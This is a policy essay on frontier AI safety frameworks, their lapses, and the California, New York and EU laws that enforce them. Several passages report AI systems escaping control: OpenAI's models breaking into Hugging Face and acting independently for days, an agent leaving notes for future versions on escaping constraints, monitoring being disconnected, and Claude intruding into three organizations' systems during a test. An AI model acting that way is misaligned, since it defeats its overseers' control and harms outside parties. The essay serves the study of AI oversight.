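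Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the Trust requests one, or if a report covers "highly capable" models and its redactions hide important information. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. The company told securities regulators in November that it had met that threshold, so the requirement will probably apply to its next heavily redacted report.

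Anthropic commissioned METR's critical review of part of its February 2026 Risk Report before any rule required it to. This was an early trial of external review, but a company is free not to repeat a voluntary review that went badly.

Anthropic also promises to commission an outside compliance review about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewer could find that Anthropic had published a report late or skipped an approval, but wouldn't judge whether the company was right about a model's danger. As of late May 2026, Anthropic's page of policy updates didn't mention any such review being completed.

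OpenAI makes fewer promises about outside review. It will have third parties test a model or its safeguards if it decides that a launch warrants testing and good testers are available. For example, the security firm Irregular tested Astra. The Safety Advisory Group may also ask for independent opinions but doesn't have to.

### Lapses at Anthropic

Anthropic itself published the first list of lapses in October 2024, after a year under its policy. The list included the tests that left out basic techniques and those that weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic had also finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and, without amending the policy, had replaced the tasks it specified for testing autonomy.

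Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for reporting them, because an outsider would have had little chance of noticing a test that finished three days late. But for three of the four, the remedy included changing the policy. Anthropic extended the deadline to six months, cleared up the ambiguity about the autonomy tasks, and dropped the fixed buffer. It concluded that it needed both more flexible rules and a better way to track its compliance.

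Changing a bad rule is sensible, but if a company often responds to a lapse by rewriting the rule, its compliance record will look better than its behavior. A similar sequence began in the spring of 2026, when a critic argued that Anthropic had published its risk discussion of Mythos Preview too late. In May, Anthropic revised the rule for such updates. Its changelog describes the revision as a refinement and doesn't mention the complaint.

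### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The most detailed accusation of a breach concerns OpenAI. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards against misalignment that this rating should have triggered.

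OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, didn't find the text ambiguous and thought OpenAI should have followed its plan or changed it before releasing the model.

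The disputed passage is in a table with one column describing each danger and another listing the safeguards for it. The condition about autonomy is in the description of the danger. The list of safeguards requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use and doesn't mention autonomy, so the Midas Project's reading fits the text better. OpenAI's reading is possible, because the description of the danger shows what the safeguards are for, but OpenAI can't expect outsiders to assume a condition that the published requirement doesn't include.

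OpenAI treated its uncertainty about GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity ability differently from its uncertainty about the model's long-range autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, but applied the rating as a precaution. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but relied on substitute tests and concluded that the safeguards weren't necessary.

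### The accusations after Hugging Face

Autonomy came up again in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) reported that the models had apparently operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. Even under his reading, the framework might not have covered the incident, because the rule applies to large-scale internal use and the models were taking a test.

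Johnston, Calvin and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network also suggested that the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. OpenAI didn't say whether it agreed. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's safety committee. Johnston acknowledged that the threshold's wording left room for dispute. It refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most serious kind.

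In August, state attorneys general wrote in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. They cited reports that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Their complaint doesn't depend on whether the models met OpenAI's Critical threshold, so OpenAI can't answer it just by interpreting that threshold.

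### California turns the promise into a duty

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, legally requires the largest developers to follow their frameworks (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

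The framework has to cover ten topics, including security for unreleased weights, outside assessments and risks from internal use. It must explain how the developer defines its thresholds and tests for them, but the law doesn't set the thresholds. Johnston described the duty as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

A developer can amend its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification, so a company that expected to break one of its rules could change the rule first and comply with the new version. It would have to make the change public, roughly as Anthropic already did with its changelog.

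Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual sales of $50 billion takes in about every ten minutes. A fine adds to *k*, the loss from breaking a promise in the earlier arithmetic, but one this small would rarely make a large company delay a valuable model. Being the first developer to lose such a case would probably hurt more than the fine. SB 53 doesn't give any official the power to halt a model.

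The law may have more effect through the company's own employees. It protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law. Instead of only complaining internally, they can now go directly to the attorney general, who can sue the company. If an employee is fired and shows that the report contributed to the firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the employee monthly updates on the investigation.

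Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it is unclear whether this would cover another incident like the one at Hugging Face. Most of the definition requires that someone is killed or injured, or that a catastrophic risk materializes. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to elicit such behavior. OpenAI's models were being tested for hacking ability, so lawyers could argue about both conditions.

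OpenAI asked for a broader law in August. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and quoted an expert who thought the request might also hold back competitors. Safety and competitive advantage are both plausible motives. OpenAI had already paid for such monitoring after the incident, so a legal requirement would cost its rivals more.

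### New York follows

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, imposes the same duty to publish and follow a framework, lets the developer set the thresholds, and applies the same 30-day rule to changes.

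New York's amended RAISE Act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

New York will also have a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts this with the narrower powers of California's agency. Both states require summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule in California, but needs the office's agreement to do so in New York.

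A large developer can't develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the office. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, but not safety. Although the requirement is a little like a license, the office can't block a model for having weak safeguards.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned that both state laws could be prime targets of President Trump's executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

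### One document for the law, another for ambition

Developers have responded by separating what the law requires from what they promise voluntarily. Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy its "voluntary framework". In a footnote, it says it uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense, which includes threats to human existence, and covers SB 53's more specific definition in separate compliance frameworks.

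OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, is in some ways broader than the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework. It uses California's bar of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is far below the Preparedness Framework's bar, and it also covers manipulation and loss of control. Its highest tier for cyberattacks has almost the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold.

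But the legal document omits the promise to halt development of a Critical model. In its section on safety measures, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high. To enforce the halt, a California prosecutor would first have to show that it was part of OpenAI's legal framework. The prosecutor would have some basis for arguing this, since OpenAI says the two documents together set out its practices, but the company could reply that it had kept them separate.

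Having two documents makes sense because the legal definitions differ from the companies' own, and because a developer that risked a fine for every missed goal would set easier goals. Anthropic could hardly publish an ambitious safety roadmap if it faced that risk. But this arrangement gives regulators the least power over the most demanding promises.

The voluntary documents still have some legal weight. SB 53 prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its management of catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. A company can drop a voluntary promise, but it may violate the law if it claims to be keeping a promise it has dropped. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would protect many statements based on a disputed reading of a promise.

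### Europe's stronger powers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish a framework. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and a company that signs it commits to writing a safety and security framework and putting it into effect. The code is detailed enough that METR (2025) based a sample framework on it, which any developer can copy.

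Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the code, but they still define their own levels of risk and can revise their frameworks. OpenAI says it will assess its framework at least once a year and correct any failure to follow the code.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is more. For the company with $50 billion in sales, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' sales. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing.

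| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Must a developer have a framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code |
| Must it follow the framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code |
| Who sets the thresholds? | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Can officials stop a model? | No | Not over its safeguards | They can take it off the EU market |
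| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of annual sales or €15 million |
| How can the text change? | Publish it with a reason within 30 days | Same as California | Developer updates it and records why |

### Models below the line

All three legal regimes use training computation to determine which models they cover. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and the two states' is 10^26. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote for Anthropic that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

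California and New York count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as the original training, toward a model's total compute. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total of 9 × 10^25 is too low for the model to be a frontier model in either state, however capable it is. If the developer later trains it with another 2 × 10^25 operations, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered.

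If Kaplan's figures include every stage that the law counts, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are outside the main duties of SB 53. Anthropic probably still needs a framework, because the law covers any company with at least one model above the threshold, and the word "most" suggests that Anthropic has one. But SB 53 requires the framework, transparency reports at launch and incident reports only for models above the threshold. Anthropic publishes system cards for its other models as a matter of policy.

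The gap will widen if training keeps getting more efficient. Suppose better methods triple what a developer gets from each operation every year, as in Anthropic's example. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, barely above even the EU's threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

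Voluntary frameworks can also cover models trained with less compute than the legal threshold. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework, unlike its legal document, doesn't depend on that threshold. For a very capable model that falls below it, the voluntary promise may be the only one that applies, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to keep it.

### Enforcement so far

The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was the first public test of SB 53. When Nolan asked in February, the California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

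In October 2026, after consulting its panel of scientific experts, the European Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they secure, test and monitor their models. It asked about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and three incidents at Anthropic. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that Irregular, which was running tests for Anthropic, had accidentally given Claude a real internet connection in what was supposed to be a simulation. Claude then got into the systems of three organizations using fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

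The Commission received the companies' answers on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision might be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company.

The case may depend on whether the AI Act applies to a model that is still in testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules wouldn't apply during testing, but would apply once a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the courts accept this, developers will have a strong reason to contain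 their tests properly, but the Commission will be able to act only after a model has escaped.

The US government acted much faster in June 2026, without using a framework law. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered the company to suspend foreign access to both models, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The order was an export-control directive based on national security powers, so it didn't depend on whether Anthropic had followed its own policy.

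## Do the frameworks amount to risk management?

A developer can keep every promise in its framework and still expose the public to more risk than people would accept. The laws in California, New York and the EU let developers set their own thresholds, and a capability threshold doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear regulators have had to decide that, and their methods can be used to judge the frameworks.

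### What other industries do

Most dangerous industries manage risk in roughly the same steps. Siméon Campos, who was working on AI standards at the time, set them out under the name simeon_c (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. An organization should:

- decide how much risk it will tolerate, in terms of both likelihood and severity;
- search systematically for everything that could go wrong;
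- estimate how likely and how severe each risk is;
- change the project until every risk is within the limit;
- monitor the risks while the project runs;
- tell the people exposed to the risks how large they are.

ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, covers many of the same topics, although Campos reported that specialists from the medical device industry consider it extremely weak. High-risk industries also rely on independent checks, so that the people who want a project to go ahead aren't the only ones judging its safety.

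The limits can be precise. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from several industries. US aviation allows no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries have a similar band between unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk, in which an operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

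Precise limits can be inconsistent. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British regulators accept a yearly chance of one in a million when companies transport dangerous substances. Swiss regulators accept one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels, which is 100,000 times stricter. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from another industry or country, and few seem to have derived them by systematically comparing costs and benefits. AI developers therefore can't just look up the right number. But outsiders can see the British and Swiss limits and dispute them.

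### What a capability threshold leaves out

Suppose terrorists attempt ten biological attacks a year. A new AI model raises each attempt's chance of success by two percentage points, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. On average, the model adds 2,000 deaths a year (10 × 0.02 × 10,000). Safeguards that prevent 95 percent of the extra successes would reduce that to 100 deaths a year.

A developer with a capability threshold at two points of uplift would add the safeguards and release the model. It would know when to act, but would never have to decide whether 100 deaths a year is acceptable. A developer with a risk threshold would have to decide that first. If it had set the limit at 50 deaths a year, it would need better safeguards, however well it had followed its framework.

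The two kinds of threshold also respond to different events. If the number of attempts doubled, the expected deaths would double to 200, but the model's abilities would be the same, so it would not cross any new capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues therefore call ability an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, what resources they have and how well society has prepared.

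The developer would also have to choose the right kind of limit, because the example model would pass one kind and fail another. Many regulators accept a one-in-a-million chance per year that an activity kills any particular person. Spread over eight billion people, 2,000 deaths is a chance of 1 in 4 million each, so the model would pass even without safeguards. Regulators often set a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. With safeguards, the model would still cause one extra attack every 100 years on average. For accidents with a tenth as many deaths, the most lenient limit in the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite is once in a million years, so the model would exceed it by a factor of 10,000. This comparison is rough, because those limits cover things like a tunnel or a type of transport, while people use an AI model all over the world.

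Developers also set thresholds separately for each danger, even though the risks add up. US regulators used to limit three dangers of a rocket launch separately, at 30 in a million each, and later replaced those limits with a single combined limit about equal to their sum. None of the three leading AI companies has a comparable limit on the combined risk from weapons, hacking and loss of control.

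Koessler and colleagues propose keeping capability thresholds and using risk thresholds to help set them. In the example, a limit of 50 deaths a year and safeguards that prevent 95 percent of successes allow an uplift of one percentage point (10 × 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.05 = 50). The developer could write that figure into its framework as the level above which it needs stronger safeguards, and then test only for uplift.

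### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checks twelve frameworks against established risk management. The researchers, who include Campos, work at SaferAI. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas. One researcher did most of the initial scoring, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results.

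| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best practice of each peer, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The criteria behind the low scores come from an earlier paper by Campos and others. The researchers call them an aspirational benchmark, based on industries that have had decades to develop their methods. They scored only whether each company had made a commitment in writing, without judging the quality of the commitment or what the company does in practice. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Google DeepMind scored slightly below Meta, but two other groups of graders rank it well above Meta, partly because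 they also count safety research and published test results. The overall scores are therefore less useful than the individual findings about what companies have left out.

A few companies did well on testing. At the time, Anthropic scored 100 percent for specifying how often it would test, and OpenAI scored 90 percent for its methods of drawing out a model's full ability. But seven of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on how often they would test, and five scored zero on methods. The companies did better at explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, with ten scoring at least 50 percent. Even the highest-scoring companies had large gaps in the other steps of risk management.

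**Identifying risks.** No company committed to a process for finding dangers it hadn't already thought of. Most monitor two to four kinds of danger and don't explain why they left others out. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly objected that OpenAI's framework covers only dangers that the company has named and can measure. This problem arose in practice in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of a danger that had no threshold in its policy.

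No framework gives probabilities for the ways a model might cause harm. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to score risks, but doesn't seem to connect the scores to particular scenarios. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of different harms in words. These two companies come closest to estimating risk, but neither has capability thresholds by METR's definition, so neither has promised to act when a model reaches a particular level of ability.

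Every company scored below 25 percent on setting a tolerable level of risk. OpenAI puts a number on severe harm but doesn't say what probability of that harm it would accept. In the example, that would mean stating the 10,000 deaths without saying how often they would be tolerable.

**Treating the risk.** No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often jailbreaks may succeed. Developers can measure this, and OpenAI did when it tested Astra, but its framework doesn't state whether a refusal rate of 91.5 percent is enough. Safeguards against a model escaping human control were the weakest part, with a median score of 6 percent.

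Ten of the twelve frameworks scored 10 percent or less for monitoring changes outside the model, such as more capable attackers. These changes could double the deaths in the example even if the model stayed the same.

Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. None promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference. Anthropic has since given that right to the reviewers of its Risk Reports, except for confidential material.

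Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, so their figures don't reflect the February 2026 rewrite. The new Risk Reports would probably raise Anthropic's score for analyzing risks. Its score of 50 percent for promising to halt development, the highest of any company, would probably fall.

Other graders agree that OpenAI is relatively strong at analysis. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute ranked the company first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a range of outside testers. That grade covers what OpenAI does as well as what it has written, and it is based mostly on testing, which was already one of the stronger parts of OpenAI's framework.

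### What OpenAI's framework guarantees

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines what the framework obliges anyone to do. It borrows a method from the study of how people use objects, which distinguishes between what an object allows, encourages, requests and demands. In these terms, a speed bump requests that drivers slow down, while a locked gate demands that they stop. The paper applies the same scale to the framework's provisions for OpenAI's chief executive, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee.

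The researchers found that OpenAI's framework contains requests but no requirements. OpenAI requests tests for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but the chief executive decides how much to spend on them and, in the researchers' reading, can skip them altogether. The researchers also compared the framework with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk compiled at MIT, and found that OpenAI requests tests for only some of the risks in three of those kinds.

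The study's title is stronger than its evidence. The researchers argue partly that the framework is "materially nothing more" than a PDF file, but by that standard no written policy could guarantee anything. The 24 categories include unfair discrimination, environmental harm and the rights of AI systems, which a policy on catastrophes has good reason to leave out. OpenAI tests for some of the other risks under different policies. The researchers also concluded that OpenAI encourages the release of models with a "medium" ability to cause severe harm, because it removed that level from the framework. Any threshold leaves some models just below it, so this objection is about where OpenAI set the threshold.

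Coggins and colleagues are more convincing when they criticize OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track. They point out that a danger can be severe without being measurable, new, immediate or impossible to remedy. In ordinary risk management, a severe danger that nobody can measure well would be a reason for more caution.

### Can anyone estimate the odds?

Campos made that argument in 2023. He wrote that in risk management, "we don't know" is a failure, because the aim is to show that the risk is below an acceptable level. He found three main faults in the new policies. Their thresholds were vague and included no probabilities, they lacked a process for finding risks comprehensively, and their escape clause, in his view, undid the commitments. He wanted companies to call the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to state openly that they could not show the commitments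 were sufficient.

He also proposed that a group of forecasters and experts in AI and risk management estimate the missing numbers, such as the yearly chance that Russia or China steals a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards, and the chance that someone then uses it to build a biological weapon. The group would publish its methods along with its results.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI*, gave the main reply. (He disclosed in the article that he is married to Anthropic's president.) Nuclear engineers assess a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor's core, and drug regulators look at measured effects on patients. Nobody has such evidence about a future AI model, because there are no past attacks to count and no dangerous model to study. Well-founded numerical risk estimates may be impossible until the models exist, and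 by then the risk may already be significant. He thought that mature risk management could take decades to develop. In the meantime, he wanted companies to treat their frameworks like their products, releasing an early version and improving it.

If the example allowed for anywhere from 1 to 100 attempts a year and an uplift of 0.2 to 20 percentage points, expected deaths would range from 20 to 200,000 a year without safeguards and from 1 to 10,000 with them. A limit of 100 is of little use when the estimate could be a hundred times lower or higher. A trial with volunteers could narrow the range for uplift, but no test of a model can show how many groups will attempt an attack. This is the best argument for basing the trigger on ability, which a developer can at least partly measure.

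But a developer that doesn't estimate the risk still accepts some level of it. If it decides that 95 percent effective safeguards are good enough, it has accepted whatever harm gets past them, even if it never calculates how much that is. A rough estimate would at least show others what it had accepted and which assumptions mattered most.

Campos also pointed out that nuclear engineers started from a similar position. In the 1970s, reactors had failed too rarely to provide useful statistics, so the data couldn't settle disagreements between the industry and its critics about the true failure rate. Engineers estimated the probabilities anyway and got better with practice. US regulators now require reactor designs to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, and the best plants in operation achieve about 1 in a million. The argument for releasing safety frameworks early and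 improving them over time should apply to risk estimates too.

Karnofsky suggested that critics focus less on rigor and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they left open. But frequent revision isn't always progress. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI published a draft with specific capability thresholds, then removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's cyberattack thresholds. If xAI had set a limit on the risk itself, it would have had a fixed standard by which to defend the change.

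His reply has also become weaker for some dangers since 2024. Developers estimating the risk of hacking can now draw on both models that can break into well-defended software and real incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. His argument holds up much better for biological weapons, because there is still no known case to study.

Koessler and colleagues also thought estimates were too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision, so they recommended using them as one consideration among several. If an estimate exceeded the limit, for example, the developer might have to inform its board or a regulator, or run more thorough tests. This seems a sensible compromise, because developers can make some use of an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of 100 without approving or blocking a model on that basis alone.

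Risk thresholds, like capability thresholds, give a company a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy is to split the estimate among people who can't see the total. One expert might estimate how much a model helps someone acquire a virus and another how much it helps them release it. Koessler and colleagues also thought governments should ultimately set the limits, because they have the most legitimate claim to decide what risks a society accepts.

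### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has moved closest to this kind of assessment. Since February 2026, its policy has required regular Risk Reports on residual risk, the danger that remains after safeguards. A system card mostly describes what one model can do, but in a Risk Report Anthropic must explain how its models' abilities, the possible routes to harm and its active safeguards fit together, and estimate the overall level of risk. It must also give its reasoning on whether the benefits to the world justify training and releasing its models.

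Anthropic expects to publish a report every three to six months. Each covers the whole company, including models that only its own staff use. For every danger in the policy, Anthropic describes the threat, the relevant models, its safeguards, the remaining risk and its plans. It also gives its marginal risk and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risks from sabotage by AI and from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The risk from new weapons got the highest rating, low with substantial uncertainty, but the only current safeguard Anthropic listed specifically for them was to keep monitoring what its models could do. That rating depended almost entirely on Anthropic's belief that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet help anyone develop such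 weapons.

Anthropic's ratings are words with no probabilities attached, so an outsider can't tell whether "very low" means one chance in a thousand or one in a million, or whether two "low" risks are the same size. For sabotage, Anthropic did give a figure for potential severity, saying it was concerned about cases that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50 percent or more. But this is a proportional increase, and Koessler and colleagues warn against measuring risk that way, since 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more from sharks. A 50 percent increase adds five percentage points to a 10 percent chance of catastrophe but almost nothing to a one-in-a-million chance.

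Outsiders also have to take much of the evidence on trust. GovAI considered the reports valuable but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* pointed out that the rating for automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

Anthropic concluded in February that its work so far would "pass a societal cost-benefit test". It reasoned that the risks were low and that continuing kept it in a position to do potentially beneficial things, such as making safety practices workable and informing the world about AI. In a report of more than 100 pages, it gave about four to these benefits and less than one to the overall comparison of risks and benefits.

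Shipping regulators have used a firmer method to compare benefits with risks. They borrowed a ratio from aviation for how much benefit an activity must bring to outweigh one expected death, and estimated the benefit from companies' revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery, but the method's result can go against the industry. Anthropic set no level of risk at which its own benefits would no longer be enough, and almost any release helps the company keep its position.

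The second report, published on 14 August, raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. It also disclosed an internal system, Model 2, that Anthropic had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A policy limited to products would not have had to cover that model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, describes the risk from automated research as unchanged at low, although Anthropic had rated it very low in February.

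*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic analyzed misalignment more formally than it analyzed weapons and automated research. Nuclear engineers began by breaking a risk into parts, which lets critics dispute one step at a time. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, had been skeptical of the Risk Reports but decided he was wrong, because Anthropic was revealing alarming information it could have kept to itself.

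The most important disclosure was that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons had not been running on some contractor chats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with those safeguards, until April 2026. So when Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons in February 2026, it listed the classifiers among its safeguards without having noticed the gap. It has since raised that rating, though not above low.

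Contractors are probably much less likely than anonymous customers to be planning an attack, so the gap may have added little risk. But an estimate of residual risk assumes that the safeguards are working, and even a small gap can make the estimate far too low. In the example, suppose a tenth of the dangerous conversations had gone through a channel with no safeguards. The developer would still believe it was preventing 95 percent of the extra attacks, but it would actually be preventing 85.5 percent, and the expected deaths would be 290 a year instead of 100.

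## Is publishing such a framework a forecast of danger?

A developer can promise "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y" without predicting that any model will ever do X, just as a school can hold a fire drill without predicting a fire, so people with opposite expectations about AI can sign the same promise.

The promise makes a developer's later conduct easier to interpret. Suppose a company has promised to add safeguard Y to any model that can do X, and it always keeps its word. If it releases a model without Y, outsiders can conclude that it judged the model unable to do X. Without the promise, the missing safeguard could also mean that the company saw the danger and ignored it. This inference holds only for dangers the framework sets a threshold for, and only as far as people trust the company.

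Still, people rarely prepare for dangers they consider far-fetched. OpenAI tracks a danger only if there is a plausible path from the model to severe harm, so listing it amounts to claiming that it is possible and grave. The list doesn't show how likely the company thinks it is.

### What preparing reveals

People who pay to prepare for a danger presumably believe in it at least a little, but they may still think it unlikely. Under the cost-loss rule from weather forecasting, preparation that costs *C* and averts a loss of *L* is worthwhile whenever the probability of the danger is above *C* divided by *L*. With a cost of 1 and a loss of 1,000, the cutoff is 0.1 percent.

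Suppose three developers put the probability at 0.05, 0.2 and 50 percent, and only the last two prepare. An outsider who sees a developer preparing can rule out the lowest estimate, but can't tell whether the developer thinks the danger is remote or as likely as not. The outsider learns even less when the possible loss is larger. If the loss were 100,000, the cutoff would fall to 0.001 percent and all three would prepare.

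A developer may count a much smaller loss than the public would suffer. A company can't lose more than everything it owns, however many people an attack kills. If it would bear only 20 of the 1,000, a purely selfish company would prepare only if it put the chance of that loss above 5 percent. Preparation is therefore stronger evidence of danger when it comes from a selfish company than from a conscientious one, provided that neither benefits from preparing in some other way.

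Companies usually get other benefits from a framework, which can attract recruits, reassure customers, or persuade lawmakers that they needn't write rules of their own. If these benefits are worth *B*, preparing is worthwhile whenever the probability is above (*C* − *B*) / *L*.

| Cost of preparing | Loss the developer counts | Side benefit | Preparing pays if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
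| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1,000 | more than 1 | No minimum |

A company could publish a framework even if it thought the danger was imaginary. The sixteen developers that signed the Seoul commitments on the same day probably didn't share a forecast. Governments were hosting the summit, so not signing would have been awkward.

A conditional promise also differs from a fire drill in that most of its cost comes only if a model reaches the threshold. A strict promise is therefore cheapest for a developer that doesn't expect to have to keep it. Suppose writing the promise costs $1 million and keeping it would cost $200 million. A developer that puts the chance of reaching the threshold at 1 percent expects to pay $3 million in total, while one that puts it at 50 percent expects to pay $101 million.

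Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. By Karnofsky's account, its leaders saw a reasonable chance at the time of crossing the next thresholds within two years. The company had other reasons, but the old promise was also about to become harder to keep. Anyone who takes a strict framework as a sign of alarm and a loose one as a sign of calm could therefore get a company's expectations backwards.

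### The developers' actual forecasts

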